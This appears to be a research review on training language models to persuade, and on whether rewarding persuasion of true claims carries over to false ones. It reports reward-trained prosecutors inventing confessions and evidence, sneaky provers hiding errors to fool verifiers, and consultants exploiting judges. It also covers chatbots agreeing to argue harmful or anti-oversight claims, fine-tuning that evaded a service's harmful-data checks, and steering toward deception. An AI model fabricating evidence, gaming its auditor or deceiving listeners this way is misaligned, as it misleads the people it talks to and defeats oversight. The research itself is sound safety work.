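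A second approach was to change the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of misaligned tactic that the auditor found, and trained for 200 steps. The results against the stubborn juror were:

| Model and starting point | Change in misaligned tactics per case | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, guidance only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, guidance only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
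| 8B, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

With penalties, the models became more persuasive and used fewer misaligned tactics, but their persuasiveness rose less than it did without penalties. The original reward had increased the belief shift by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, although the comparison is rough because those runs used a different prompt and fewer steps. With the GPT-5.4-mini examples, the small models reached a balance of persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor trained this way raised the juror's belief from 10% to 82% in two speeches that used the recorded testimony and no confession, though it pressed some of that testimony hard.

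Most of the reduction came from tactics that pressure the juror. Distortions of fact were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty depends on whether a type of tactic appears at all. A prosecutor that has already invented one witness therefore receives no further penalty for inventing five more. Penalizing each fabricated claim would close that loophole.

The auditor also has to catch the fabrication. In the knuckle-cracking example, the invented trial earned 0.16 more than the honest argument on average. If the auditor catches an invention with probability p, the expected penalty is 0.3p, and fabrication stops paying when:

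0.3p > 0.16, or p > 0.53

The auditor would have to catch just over half of the fabrications. In the Old Bailey cases, it could compare every claim with a complete list of evidence. Outside the courtroom there is no such list, so a developer would need a fact-checker, usually another trained model, that can tell an invented study from an obscure one. *VeriGate* (2026), which studies step-by-step rewards in mathematics, warns that learned checkers can be biased and that the model in training can learn to exploit them. A fabrication that the checker consistently misses would still earn the full reward.

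The third remedy trained the models to recognise fabrications. Alongside the persuasion reward, the researchers gave them real and invented evidence to sort. Some items were real evidence with one detail changed, and others were real evidence reworded, so the models could not rely on length or style. The models became nearly perfect at this but used almost as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalties reduced misaligned tactics but did not make the models much better at recognising fabrications. These results suggest that the models fabricated evidence mainly because of the reward, not because they could not tell it from real evidence.

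### From conviction to truth

The prosecutors always argued for conviction, so none of this directly tests a truth-conditioned reward. But on true claims, the truth-conditioned reward is the same as the Old Bailey reward, apart from the small formatting bonus. It changes which claims the model is rewarded for defending, but still scores the arguments for those claims in the same way.

The prosecutors had real evidence, but that did not always stop the model from inventing more. In the theft case, the constable had found the clothes in a room that one of the defendants unlocked in front of him, and the model still invented a confession. True claims usually have more real evidence behind them, which should reduce the need to invent any. Even so, rewarding persuasion only for true claims, without checking the arguments, seems likely to increase fabrication too, at least against stubborn listeners.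 In the political persuasion experiments, selecting the most persuasive replies made small models slightly less accurate, which is consistent with this.

The size of the increase is much less certain. The juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had no reason to doubt a surveillance video in a Victorian courtroom. A human listener might well have dismissed it. Model listeners may also be too easily persuaded by invented documents and experts in general, because they give signs of credibility more weight than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that this kind of mismatch persisted even in the strongest model it tested.

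The fabrication counts also have a weakness, because the same model served as juror and auditor. The auditor might have missed inventions that fooled the juror, so the counts may be too low. The penalties may also have partly taught the prosecutors to avoid what that auditor could detect. The researchers repeated the comparison of remedies with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trade-offs. This suggests that the trade-offs don't depend on the choice of juror, but it doesn't resolve the concern about the auditor.

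They also had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations, and the students agreed with 95% of them. But the students saw the verdicts before judging, and the conversations came from untrained models and models trained with penalties. None came from the models trained on belief shift alone, where fabrication rose sharply. I doubt that the rise is an artefact, because some of the inventions were so blatant, but I would treat the exact numbers with some caution. The prosecutors were also all small models. A 14B version behaved similarly, but it is still much smaller than the largest current models.

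### Rewarding accurate beliefs about several facts

A developer can also discourage deception by rewarding accurate beliefs about more than one fact. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in their house-selling task, where they measured deception using the buyer's beliefs about all five features of the property. A seller who persuades the buyer by inventing a garage makes the buyer's beliefs less accurate and loses reward.

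Measuring what a listener comes to believe catches some deception that a fact-checker would miss, such as paltering, which is misleading someone without saying anything false. In one example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent talks about its responsive panel and fluid workflow. The laptop has no touchscreen, but the agent never claims that it does. A count of deceptive statements scores the conversation zero, while the belief measure scores it 0.6, because the customer now believes in three features that the laptop lacks. When 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deception, their ratings correlated more strongly with the belief measure (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61).

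The researchers compared several ways of using the measure to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower deception scores are better, and the task score measures success at selling:

| Method | Deception | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-following version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm | 0.20 | 0.41 |
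| PPO | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved deception with almost no loss in the task score, while reinforcement learning reduced deception further but lowered the task score more. The scores varied so much between dialogues that the smaller differences may not be meaningful. Asking models to be truthful did not reliably reduce deception. In the same task, it lowered deception for GPT-4o-mini from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised it for the ordinary 8B Llama model from 0.49 to 0.65. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect, for example by adding so many caveats that the buyer gets the wrong impression.

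The same idea could be applied to evidence in persuasion. After the conversation about knuckle cracking, the developer could ask the listener about the 12,000-person trial as well as about arthritis. If belief in the true claim rises from 40% to 66%, the listener's error on that claim falls by 0.26. But if belief that the invented trial took place rises from zero to 70%, the error on that claim rises by 0.70, so inventing the trial now loses the AI more reward than it gains. However, someone has to identify the claims in each conversation and establish whether they are true, which brings back the need for a fact-checker.

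A speaker can lie and still leave the listener with accurate beliefs about the facts the reward measures. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a small house with many bedrooms. If the seller lies that the house is big, the buyer may infer that it has many bedrooms, which is true and may be what the buyer cares about most. A reward based only on the buyer's belief about bedrooms would reinforce that lie. Conversely, truthfully mentioning many bathrooms could lead the buyer to expect many bedrooms in a house that has few. The researchers kept the features independent in their experiments, so their results don't show how often this would happen. It could be common in ordinary conversation, where one fact is often evidence for another.

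### When the truth labels are wrong

So far the labels have been correct. The harm from wrong labels depends on the form of the reward and on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose a fraction *e* of false claims carry the label "true", and the same fraction of true claims carry the label "false". On false claims, the average multiplier on the belief shift is then *e* for the gated reward and *e* − (1 − *e*), or 2*e* − 1, for the signed one. With 5% of labels wrong:

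| Form of reward | Average multiplier, true claims | Average multiplier, false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| Signed | +0.90 | −0.90 |

When some labels are wrong, the gated reward slightly encourages persuading people of false claims, on average, and nothing in it discourages this. With 500 true and 500 false claims, and 5% of each mislabeled, the model would be rewarded for persuading people of 475 true claims and 25 false ones. The reward is at full strength on each of those 25, because every attempt in the claim's group has the same wrong label. The signed reward still strongly discourages false persuasion overall.

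Averages like these are a good guide only if the labeling errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in its reward but not a random one. Suppose the labels come from an outdated medical reference, and 60% of the false claims about one disease are labeled "true". Then even the signed reward has an average multiplier of 2 × 0.6 − 1, or +0.2, on false claims about that disease, so the model gets more reward by persuading people of them. If it can choose which points to raise, it may also learn to steer the conversation toward subjects where the labels are wrong.

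Some ways of producing labels make systematic errors more likely. The same review describes rewards that use no answer key and treat the model's own most common answer as correct. In persuasion training, this method would label the model's settled misconceptions as true and reward it for persuading people of them. Wrong labels would also complicate any test of whether skill carries over from true claims to false ones, because a model trained on mislabeled claims could get better at false persuasion from that practice alone.

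## Experiments that train models to convince a judge when the right answer is known

Mathematics problems and reading-comprehension questions have answer keys, so researchers who train a model to argue for answers to them can see whether the training helps right answers more than wrong ones. The researchers who have done this mostly wanted to find out how people or weaker models can check a stronger model's work. They did not set out to measure whether rewarding persuasion only for true claims also makes a model better at arguing for false ones, but their experiments come close to doing so.

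### OpenAI's prover-verifier game

The oldest experiment with a reward tied to the truth appears in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. This made the model very accurate, but as a side effect its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right ones from wrong ones.

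As a remedy, the researchers added a second model to the training. One model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover.

The researchers randomly assign the prover one of two roles with equal probability. In the helpful role, they prompt it to explain the solution to a student. In the sneaky role, they also prompt it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point the flaw out. Both roles use the same weights and differ only in the prompt.

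In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it with PPO, in both roles. They add the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier, so that it also trains on the latest misleading solutions. The prover and verifier never train on the same problems.

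Only the collection of solutions passes from one round to the next. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so the fourth-round prover keeps no training from the first three rounds. It behaves differently from the first prover because it faces a verifier that is harder to fool.

### Two rewards for the prover

The researchers tried several rewards. The simplest, which they call "correctness-gated convincingness", uses the verifier's score V:

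- R = V if the answer fits the role
- R = −2 if it does not

A correct answer fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. A solution that doesn't fit its role gets −2, which is lower than practically any score the verifier gives, so it almost always does worse than one that fits.

The helpful half of this rule is a truth-conditioned persuasion reward. The prover earns more when the listener finds its solution more convincing, but only if the answer is true. The prover loses 2 points for a false answer, whereas the gated formula given earlier would give it zero. The prover also chooses which answer to defend, so the reward trains it to solve the problem as well as to argue. The sneaky half rewards persuasion only when the answer is false.

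A second reward worked better. For each problem and role, the researchers subtract the average verifier score of the prover's attempts from each attempt's own score. Calling the result V′, the reward is:

- R = V′ if the attempt is more convincing than average and fits the role
- R = −V′ if it is more convincing than average and does not fit the role
- R = −1 if it is no more convincing than average

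Suppose the prover makes four attempts at a problem, with these invented scores:

| Attempt | V | V′ | Gated, helpful | Signed, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Signed, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | +1.2 | 1.5 | +1.2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.1 | +0.8 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2 | −1 | −1.0 | −1 |

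Like the signed formula given earlier, this reward penalises the helpful prover for making a wrong answer convincing. But it also gives every unconvincing attempt −1, whether right or wrong. In the table, the helpful prover is penalised more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and found that it helped training.

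The researchers think the gated reward did worse because it let the two roles develop different styles. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to make them convincing. A verifier could then score well by recognising each role's style, without checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the gated reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. With the signed reward, the classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last.

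As the verifier improved, the sneaky prover came to write much like the helpful one. This suggests that the two roles need many of the same skills when the listener is good at checking, because a wrong solution has to look right. The sneaky prover also has to hide an error, which the helpful prover never has to do.

### What the provers learned

Within each round, both roles steadily became more convincing to the verifier. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took more training steps as the rounds went on.

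The flaws in the sneaky solutions also became subtler. An early one that scored well was supposed to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% were sold, but instead discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the seller's relatives. A solution from the fourth round worked out the cost of painting three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, using paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. Its only mistake was to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which meant buying four gallons instead of three and raised each of the two flatmates' shares from $75 to $100.

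Some late errors were easier to spot, such as the claim in another fourth-round solution that November has 11 days. But when the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This means the errors had become more concentrated and the reasoning around them had improved.

People's judgments changed too, though the evidence is much stronger for the helpful role. In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions under the 45-second limit. The researchers dropped four who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions. The prover also solved many more problems than the original model,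 but fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

About half of the solutions in this study were wrong, so the contractors couldn't have become more accurate just by trusting the prover more. The helpful prover's wrong solutions must have gained less credibility over the rounds than its correct ones, if they gained any. This is mildly reassuring about unintended errors, but it doesn't tell us how convincing the same prover's solutions would be if they were meant to mislead.

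The contractors judged deliberately wrong solutions only in an earlier pilot, which had ten participants and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the participants judged the rounds in order over about a month and may have learned or tired. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since learning should have improved their accuracy.

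The verifiers became harder to fool. To check that this didn't result only from training both roles together, the researchers trained separate provers in the sneaky role alone and tested them against the verifiers from each round. These attackers generally needed more steps to succeed against later verifiers. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round for all 8,000 steps of the attacks. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect this is because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

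In the theory behind the game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the prover can write any solution at all, the game is in equilibrium only when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one, however persuasive. Real verifiers fall well short of this, and people aren't retrained each time models learn new ways to mislead. The theory therefore gives little reassurance that a persuasive model couldn't convince the public of false claims.

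The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. The prover could choose which answer to defend. In each round they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, because it had found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Larger verifiers led to higher accuracy before the decline and generally became robust in fewer rounds, at least up to a hundredth of the prover's size. Rewarding a model for being convincing can therefore lead it to give wrong answers when the judge is weak.

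### Why the game doesn't measure carry-over

The sneaky prover became good at arguing for wrong answers, but it was trained to do that. The same weights were also trained to convince the verifier of correct answers. Either kind of training could have improved the sneaky solutions, and the experiment measures only their combined effect.

Training in one role may have affected the other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. If so, practice at giving convincing correct answers could also carry over to the sneaky role. But learning to make errors is different from learning to explain clearly, so the drop in accuracy doesn't tell us much about how large that effect would be.

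The separate sneaky provers show that a model can learn to fool the verifier without any helpful training, but they don't show whether helpful training would have made this easier to learn.

The missing experiment would train a sneaky prover starting from one trained only in the helpful role. The researchers could first prompt the helpful-only prover to be sneaky and measure how often the verifier accepted its wrong answers. They could then train it in the sneaky role and count the training steps it took to fool the verifier, as they did for the other attackers. If it needed fewer steps than an attacker starting from the original model, truthful training would have made false persuasion easier to learn. A proper test would need further controls, but most of the setup already existed in 2024.

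### Separating the answer from the argument

A newer version of the game comes closer to treating persuasion as a separate skill, because it fixes the answer before the argument begins. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) wanted to avoid the original game's loss of accuracy. They report that its prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They first trained a *solver* to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote the solver's work into a form that a small verifier could check.

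The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. The sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the researchers show it the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier.

The accuracy results on 1,024 test problems were:

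| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with a similar version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover may overstate the system's advantage, since that prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of its accuracy loss. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, as also happened in the OpenAI experiment. The faithful translator's proofs became shorter and more structured, but no people judged them.

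The faithful translator has to defend whatever answer the solver gives, which is close to persuasion on an assigned claim. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for a falsehood. The reward for attempts that are more convincing than average then changes sign, as it would under a signed truth-conditioned reward.

However, the change of sign doesn't reliably discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers. The researchers scale the verifier's scores so that the attempts at each problem have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and give any below-average attempt a flat reward of −2. Suppose four faithful translations of a wrong answer have scaled scores of about 1.3, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.3. Their rewards are −1.3, −0.5, −2 and −2. The two more convincing translations have rewards above the average of −1.45, so training makes both more likely. With four attempts, a scaled score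 can never reach 2, so an above-average argument for a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than a below-average one, and the highest reward goes to an argument only slightly more convincing than average.

In the faithful role, the translator is therefore rewarded for defending a wrong answer whenever the solver gets a problem wrong. This may do little harm to the experiment's original purpose, but it makes the design less suitable for studying whether skill at defending true answers carries over to false ones. A flat penalty for weak arguments would have to apply only when the answer is true. Like the 2024 game, the experiment also trains the translator in both roles, so it has no sneaky translator that starts from faithful training alone.

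### Debate and the lone advocate

Other experiments assign a model an answer to argue for and measure how often a judge accepts it. This lets us directly compare how much more persuasive models become when arguing for right answers and for wrong ones, although they practise or optimise arguments for both.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The persuaders could read the story, but the judge could not. In *debate*, two copies of a model defended different answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. In *consultancy*, a single model defended one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions. A tool marked quotations that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

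The researchers did not retrain the models. They made them more persuasive mainly by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and choosing the one that another model expected the judge to like best, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later did with political conversations. With the strongest persuaders, judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
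| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In debate, optimising for persuasion helped the correct side more than the incorrect side. Khan and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each side wins. The correct side had the higher rating, and its lead was larger for more persuasive models. The result held with different judges.

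In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, because the consultants improved more on incorrect answers than on correct ones. The ratio of the false-side gain to the true-side gain, which is how carry-over is measured, was therefore above 1.

Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Selecting among many arguments would then help mainly with incorrect answers, by finding deceptive approaches that the model rarely used. If so, some of the gain came from eliciting existing skill rather than from new skill. A truth-conditioned reward might have a smaller effect, since it would not reward deceptive arguments for wrong answers.

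Another explanation is the judge's readiness to agree. The language-model judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Those consultants defended wrong answers half the time, so the judge must have accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every correct one. Once a judge accepts nearly all correct answers, consultants can raise their win rate only by winning more often with wrong ones. If a consultant always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time, whether or not the consultant argued honestly.

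### What happened when researchers trained the advocates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the comparison with trained models and a less gullible judge. As a judge, unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before the consultant was trained, so they fine-tuned it on human judgments until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

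The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on existing debate transcripts, then trained it further with a form of preference optimisation. For each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident each would leave the judge in that side at the end of the debate. The model learned to favour the speech that led to higher confidence. The training data covered both sides of 1,252 questions and the reward was outcome-only, so the model was also rewarded for making the judge more confident in wrong answers. The researchers trained debaters and consultants separately, and consultants never faced an opponent.

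The trained consultant won the judge over 50% of the time, compared with 36% before preference optimisation, while the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. Those two facts imply how much the consultant improved on each side. Write T for the percentage of correct answers the judge accepts when the consultant defends them, and F for the percentage of incorrect answers it accepts. The consultant defends each kind half the time, so:

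- consultant's win rate = (T + F) / 2
- judge's accuracy = (T + 100 − F) / 2

Accuracy averaged 68% over the course of training, which makes the gap between T and F 36 points. Assuming it was 68% both before and after:

| | Correct answers accepted (T) | Incorrect answers accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 54% | 18% |
| After | 68% | 32% |
| Gain | 14 points | 14 points |

These figures are calculated from the paper's win rates and accuracy, and the paper does not report them itself. In absolute terms, the false side gained as much as the true side (a ratio of 1). In relative terms, it gained far more, since the judge's acceptance of incorrect answers rose by more than three quarters.

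The ratio is imprecise. The test used 433 questions, and if the judge saw each one from both sides, the change in accuracy could easily be off by about 4 points in either direction. The ratio could then be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training a lone advocate mostly improves its arguments for the truth.

The consultant was also trained to argue for wrong answers, so this is not strictly carry-over. But it suggests that the judge rewarded much the same things in arguments for right and wrong answers. If a model trained only on correct answers learned those same things, most of the gain should carry over to arguing for wrong ones. But such a model might learn something different, because training on wrong answers may have pushed the consultant toward ways of arguing that need no evidence.

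The changes in the consultant's speeches are consistent with that worry. After training, it quoted about 70% fewer words from the story, though the decline was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. The trained debater quoted 96% more words than before. The researchers also tested each version of the models on GPT-4o, a judge they had not used in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultant seems to have learned partly what appealed to the judge it was trained against.

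Arnesen and colleagues point out that tactics such as repetition or unsupported assertion can be equally persuasive for true and false claims. When they are, rewarding them can't help the judge find the truth. An opponent who presents better evidence makes these tactics less effective, which may be why debaters learned to use evidence and consultants did not.

### Why a gain for the truth in debate can hide a gain for falsehood

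In debate, training helped the correct side more than the incorrect side. When the trained model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than when the model from before preference optimisation did the same, a statistically significant difference. But accuracy in these debates depends only on the gap in persuasiveness between the two sides, so both could have become much more persuasive.

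In an invented example, the correct side is rated 190 Elo points above the incorrect side and wins 75% of debates. Training then adds 200 points to the model's rating when it argues for correct answers and 160 when it argues for incorrect ones. The gap grows to 230 points, and the correct side wins 79% of debates. The judge has become 4 percentage points more accurate, but the model's rating for arguing incorrect answers has risen 80% as much as its rating for arguing correct ones. A more accurate judge therefore doesn't prove that a debater has become less dangerous when it argues without an opponent.

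Most of the benefit came from the judge seeing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by changing what the judge saw, while keeping the same trained consultants:

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Giving the judge a consultant for each answer closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate, although neither consultant could see or answer the other's arguments. Rebuttals added little, since judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and had no chance to rebut the other.

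A chatbot talking with one person is much more like a consultant than a debater, because no one argues the other side unless the person looks for opposing arguments. Without those arguments, weak evidence can persuade the person and earn the model a reward. Rewarding persuasion only for true claims would remove the practice at defending false ones but would not add an opponent. A developer could add one separately, for example by having another model argue against the true claim during training. The persuader would then need evidence that could withstand rebuttal, and if the debate results are a guide, it would learn to use more of it.

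The quotation tool probably mattered too. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment had no way to check either, and Wei and colleagues saw their prosecutors invent more and more evidence. The debate results are therefore a better guide to conversations with verified sources than to ordinary ones. The results may also depend on the task. In work that Arnesen and colleagues discuss, researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern on reading comprehension but not on other kinds of question.

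### Persuasion training since 2025

More recent work has trained lone persuaders with reinforcement learning, but mostly without using whether their claims were true. Cheng and You trained theirs on opinion claims, while Liu and colleagues rewarded theirs for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs, both during the conversation and at the end. Neither experiment compares gains on true claims with gains on false ones.

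In *GOODLIAR*, Kim and Cho used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write deceptive arguments meant to overturn a language model's beliefs about mathematical and philosophical truths. This is roughly the sneaky half of the prover-verifier game on its own. Starting the same training from a model trained only for truthful persuasion would be another way to test whether that skill carries over to false claims.

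The persuader's own beliefs may also affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a workshop paper on debates about subjective questions, measured what models believed before assigning them positions and found that they argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Under a truth-conditioned reward, a model that knows the answers to its training questions would always argue for what it believes. Asking it to defend a falsehood then changes both the truth of the claim and whether the model believes it. If the model argues poorly, its disbelief might be part of the reason, and it might argue better for false claims it believes.

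## How readily a model trained to argue for the truth can be made to argue for falsehoods

When someone asks a model to argue for a false claim, the model deceives a listener only if it tries to and the attempt works. The chance of deception is therefore the product of two others:

P(deception) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The chance of an attempt is a matter of disposition, and the chance of success once the model tries is a matter of capability. The formula leaves out honest mistakes, which can mislead people without any attempt. With invented numbers, truth-conditioned training might have these effects:

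| Model and situation | Attempts | Success per attempt | Listeners deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary use | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Trained model, ordinary use | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Original model, reluctance overcome | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Trained model, reluctance overcome | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The training has made this model safer in ordinary use. But someone who can overcome its resistance to arguing for falsehoods will deceive 50% more people with it than with the original model.

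Users can also repeat a request. If each request had an independent 20% chance of getting the model to try arguing for a false claim, ten requests would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one attempt. A model that refuses once will probably refuse similar requests, so the real figure should be lower, but still higher than the single-request rate. The average success rate of these attempts may also fall if a model that had defended only the easy false claims is made to defend hard ones too.

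### The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation

The broadest measurements of how often models try to persuade come from the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE). In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. Using the conversation, a separate evaluator model classifies whether the persuader's latest message attempts to shape, reinforce or change the user's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Another model identifies refusals. Conversations normally last three rounds because the persuader tends to go off topic in longer ones.

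The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements about undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful statements, such as those encouraging violence. All the models argued for the harmless statements. Most also argued for the controversial ones and the conspiracy theories, though Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused some of them.

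The models differed most on the clearly harmful statements. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 out of 100, but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards evidently worked much better against requests for help with a crime than against requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models. The approximate results for clearly harmful statements across the two rounds of testing were:

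| Model | Attempt rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30–35% |
| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | 25% |

Conspiracy theories are the closest of the six categories to false factual claims, and refusal rates rose much less there. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, up from about zero for earlier models. In a small partial replication, *ape eval*, four downloadable models tried to promote conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. Most of the clearly harmful statements urge people to do something, so a model's refusal to argue for them is weak evidence of whether it would defend a wrong date or an invented side effect.

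The Gemini results also show how quickly a model's willingness to argue for extreme statements can change. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that after they told Google about their findings, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for such statements. Gemini 3 Pro then reversed that improvement. It still made the attempt 75% of the time when the researchers removed two sentences from its instructions, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging it to try hard.

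APE measures whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion rather than whether it succeeds, partly because it would be unethical to test whether a model can talk real people into a serious crime. Simulated listeners are a poor substitute, and an argument that fails with one listener may work with a more vulnerable one. The evaluator agreed with the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade. It was much worse at grading the strength of attempts. On a scale with 100 levels, it identified the level GPT-4o had aimed for only 2% of the time.

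APE therefore counts a weak argument as much as a strong one. If truth-conditioned training made a model argue only weakly for falsehoods, APE would still record it as willing. Tests on people, such as those in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), are needed to measure whether the arguments persuade. Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro shows why both measurements matter. It found a greater tendency to manipulate than in earlier models but no clear increase in effectiveness. The average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but as Kowal and colleagues point out, the test was too small to tell whether the change was real.

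### Instructions, removed safeguards and further training

The APE results are for general-purpose chatbots, none of which are known to have had truth-conditioned persuasion training. They suggest that an instruction or an assigned role is often enough to make a chatbot argue for a falsehood. This requires only the ability to send the model text, so it takes almost no effort or money. It may work less well on a model trained to correct false claims rather than defend them.

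If instructions fail, someone can try to remove the safeguards. That usually requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, through which some developers let customers train a hosted model on their own data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, evading the service's checks for harmful training data. They describe the fine-tuning as minimal. On the clearly harmful statements, refusal rates had ranged from 9% to 39%, depending on the subject, and fell to between 0% and 2%. Attempt rates had ranged from 48% to 91% and rose to at least 93%.

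Users can sometimes change how a downloadable model tends to behave without retraining it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as deception and manipulation. In four open models, strengthening individual patterns produced harmful behaviour up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the patterns in models that already behaved badly brought the rate almost back to normal.

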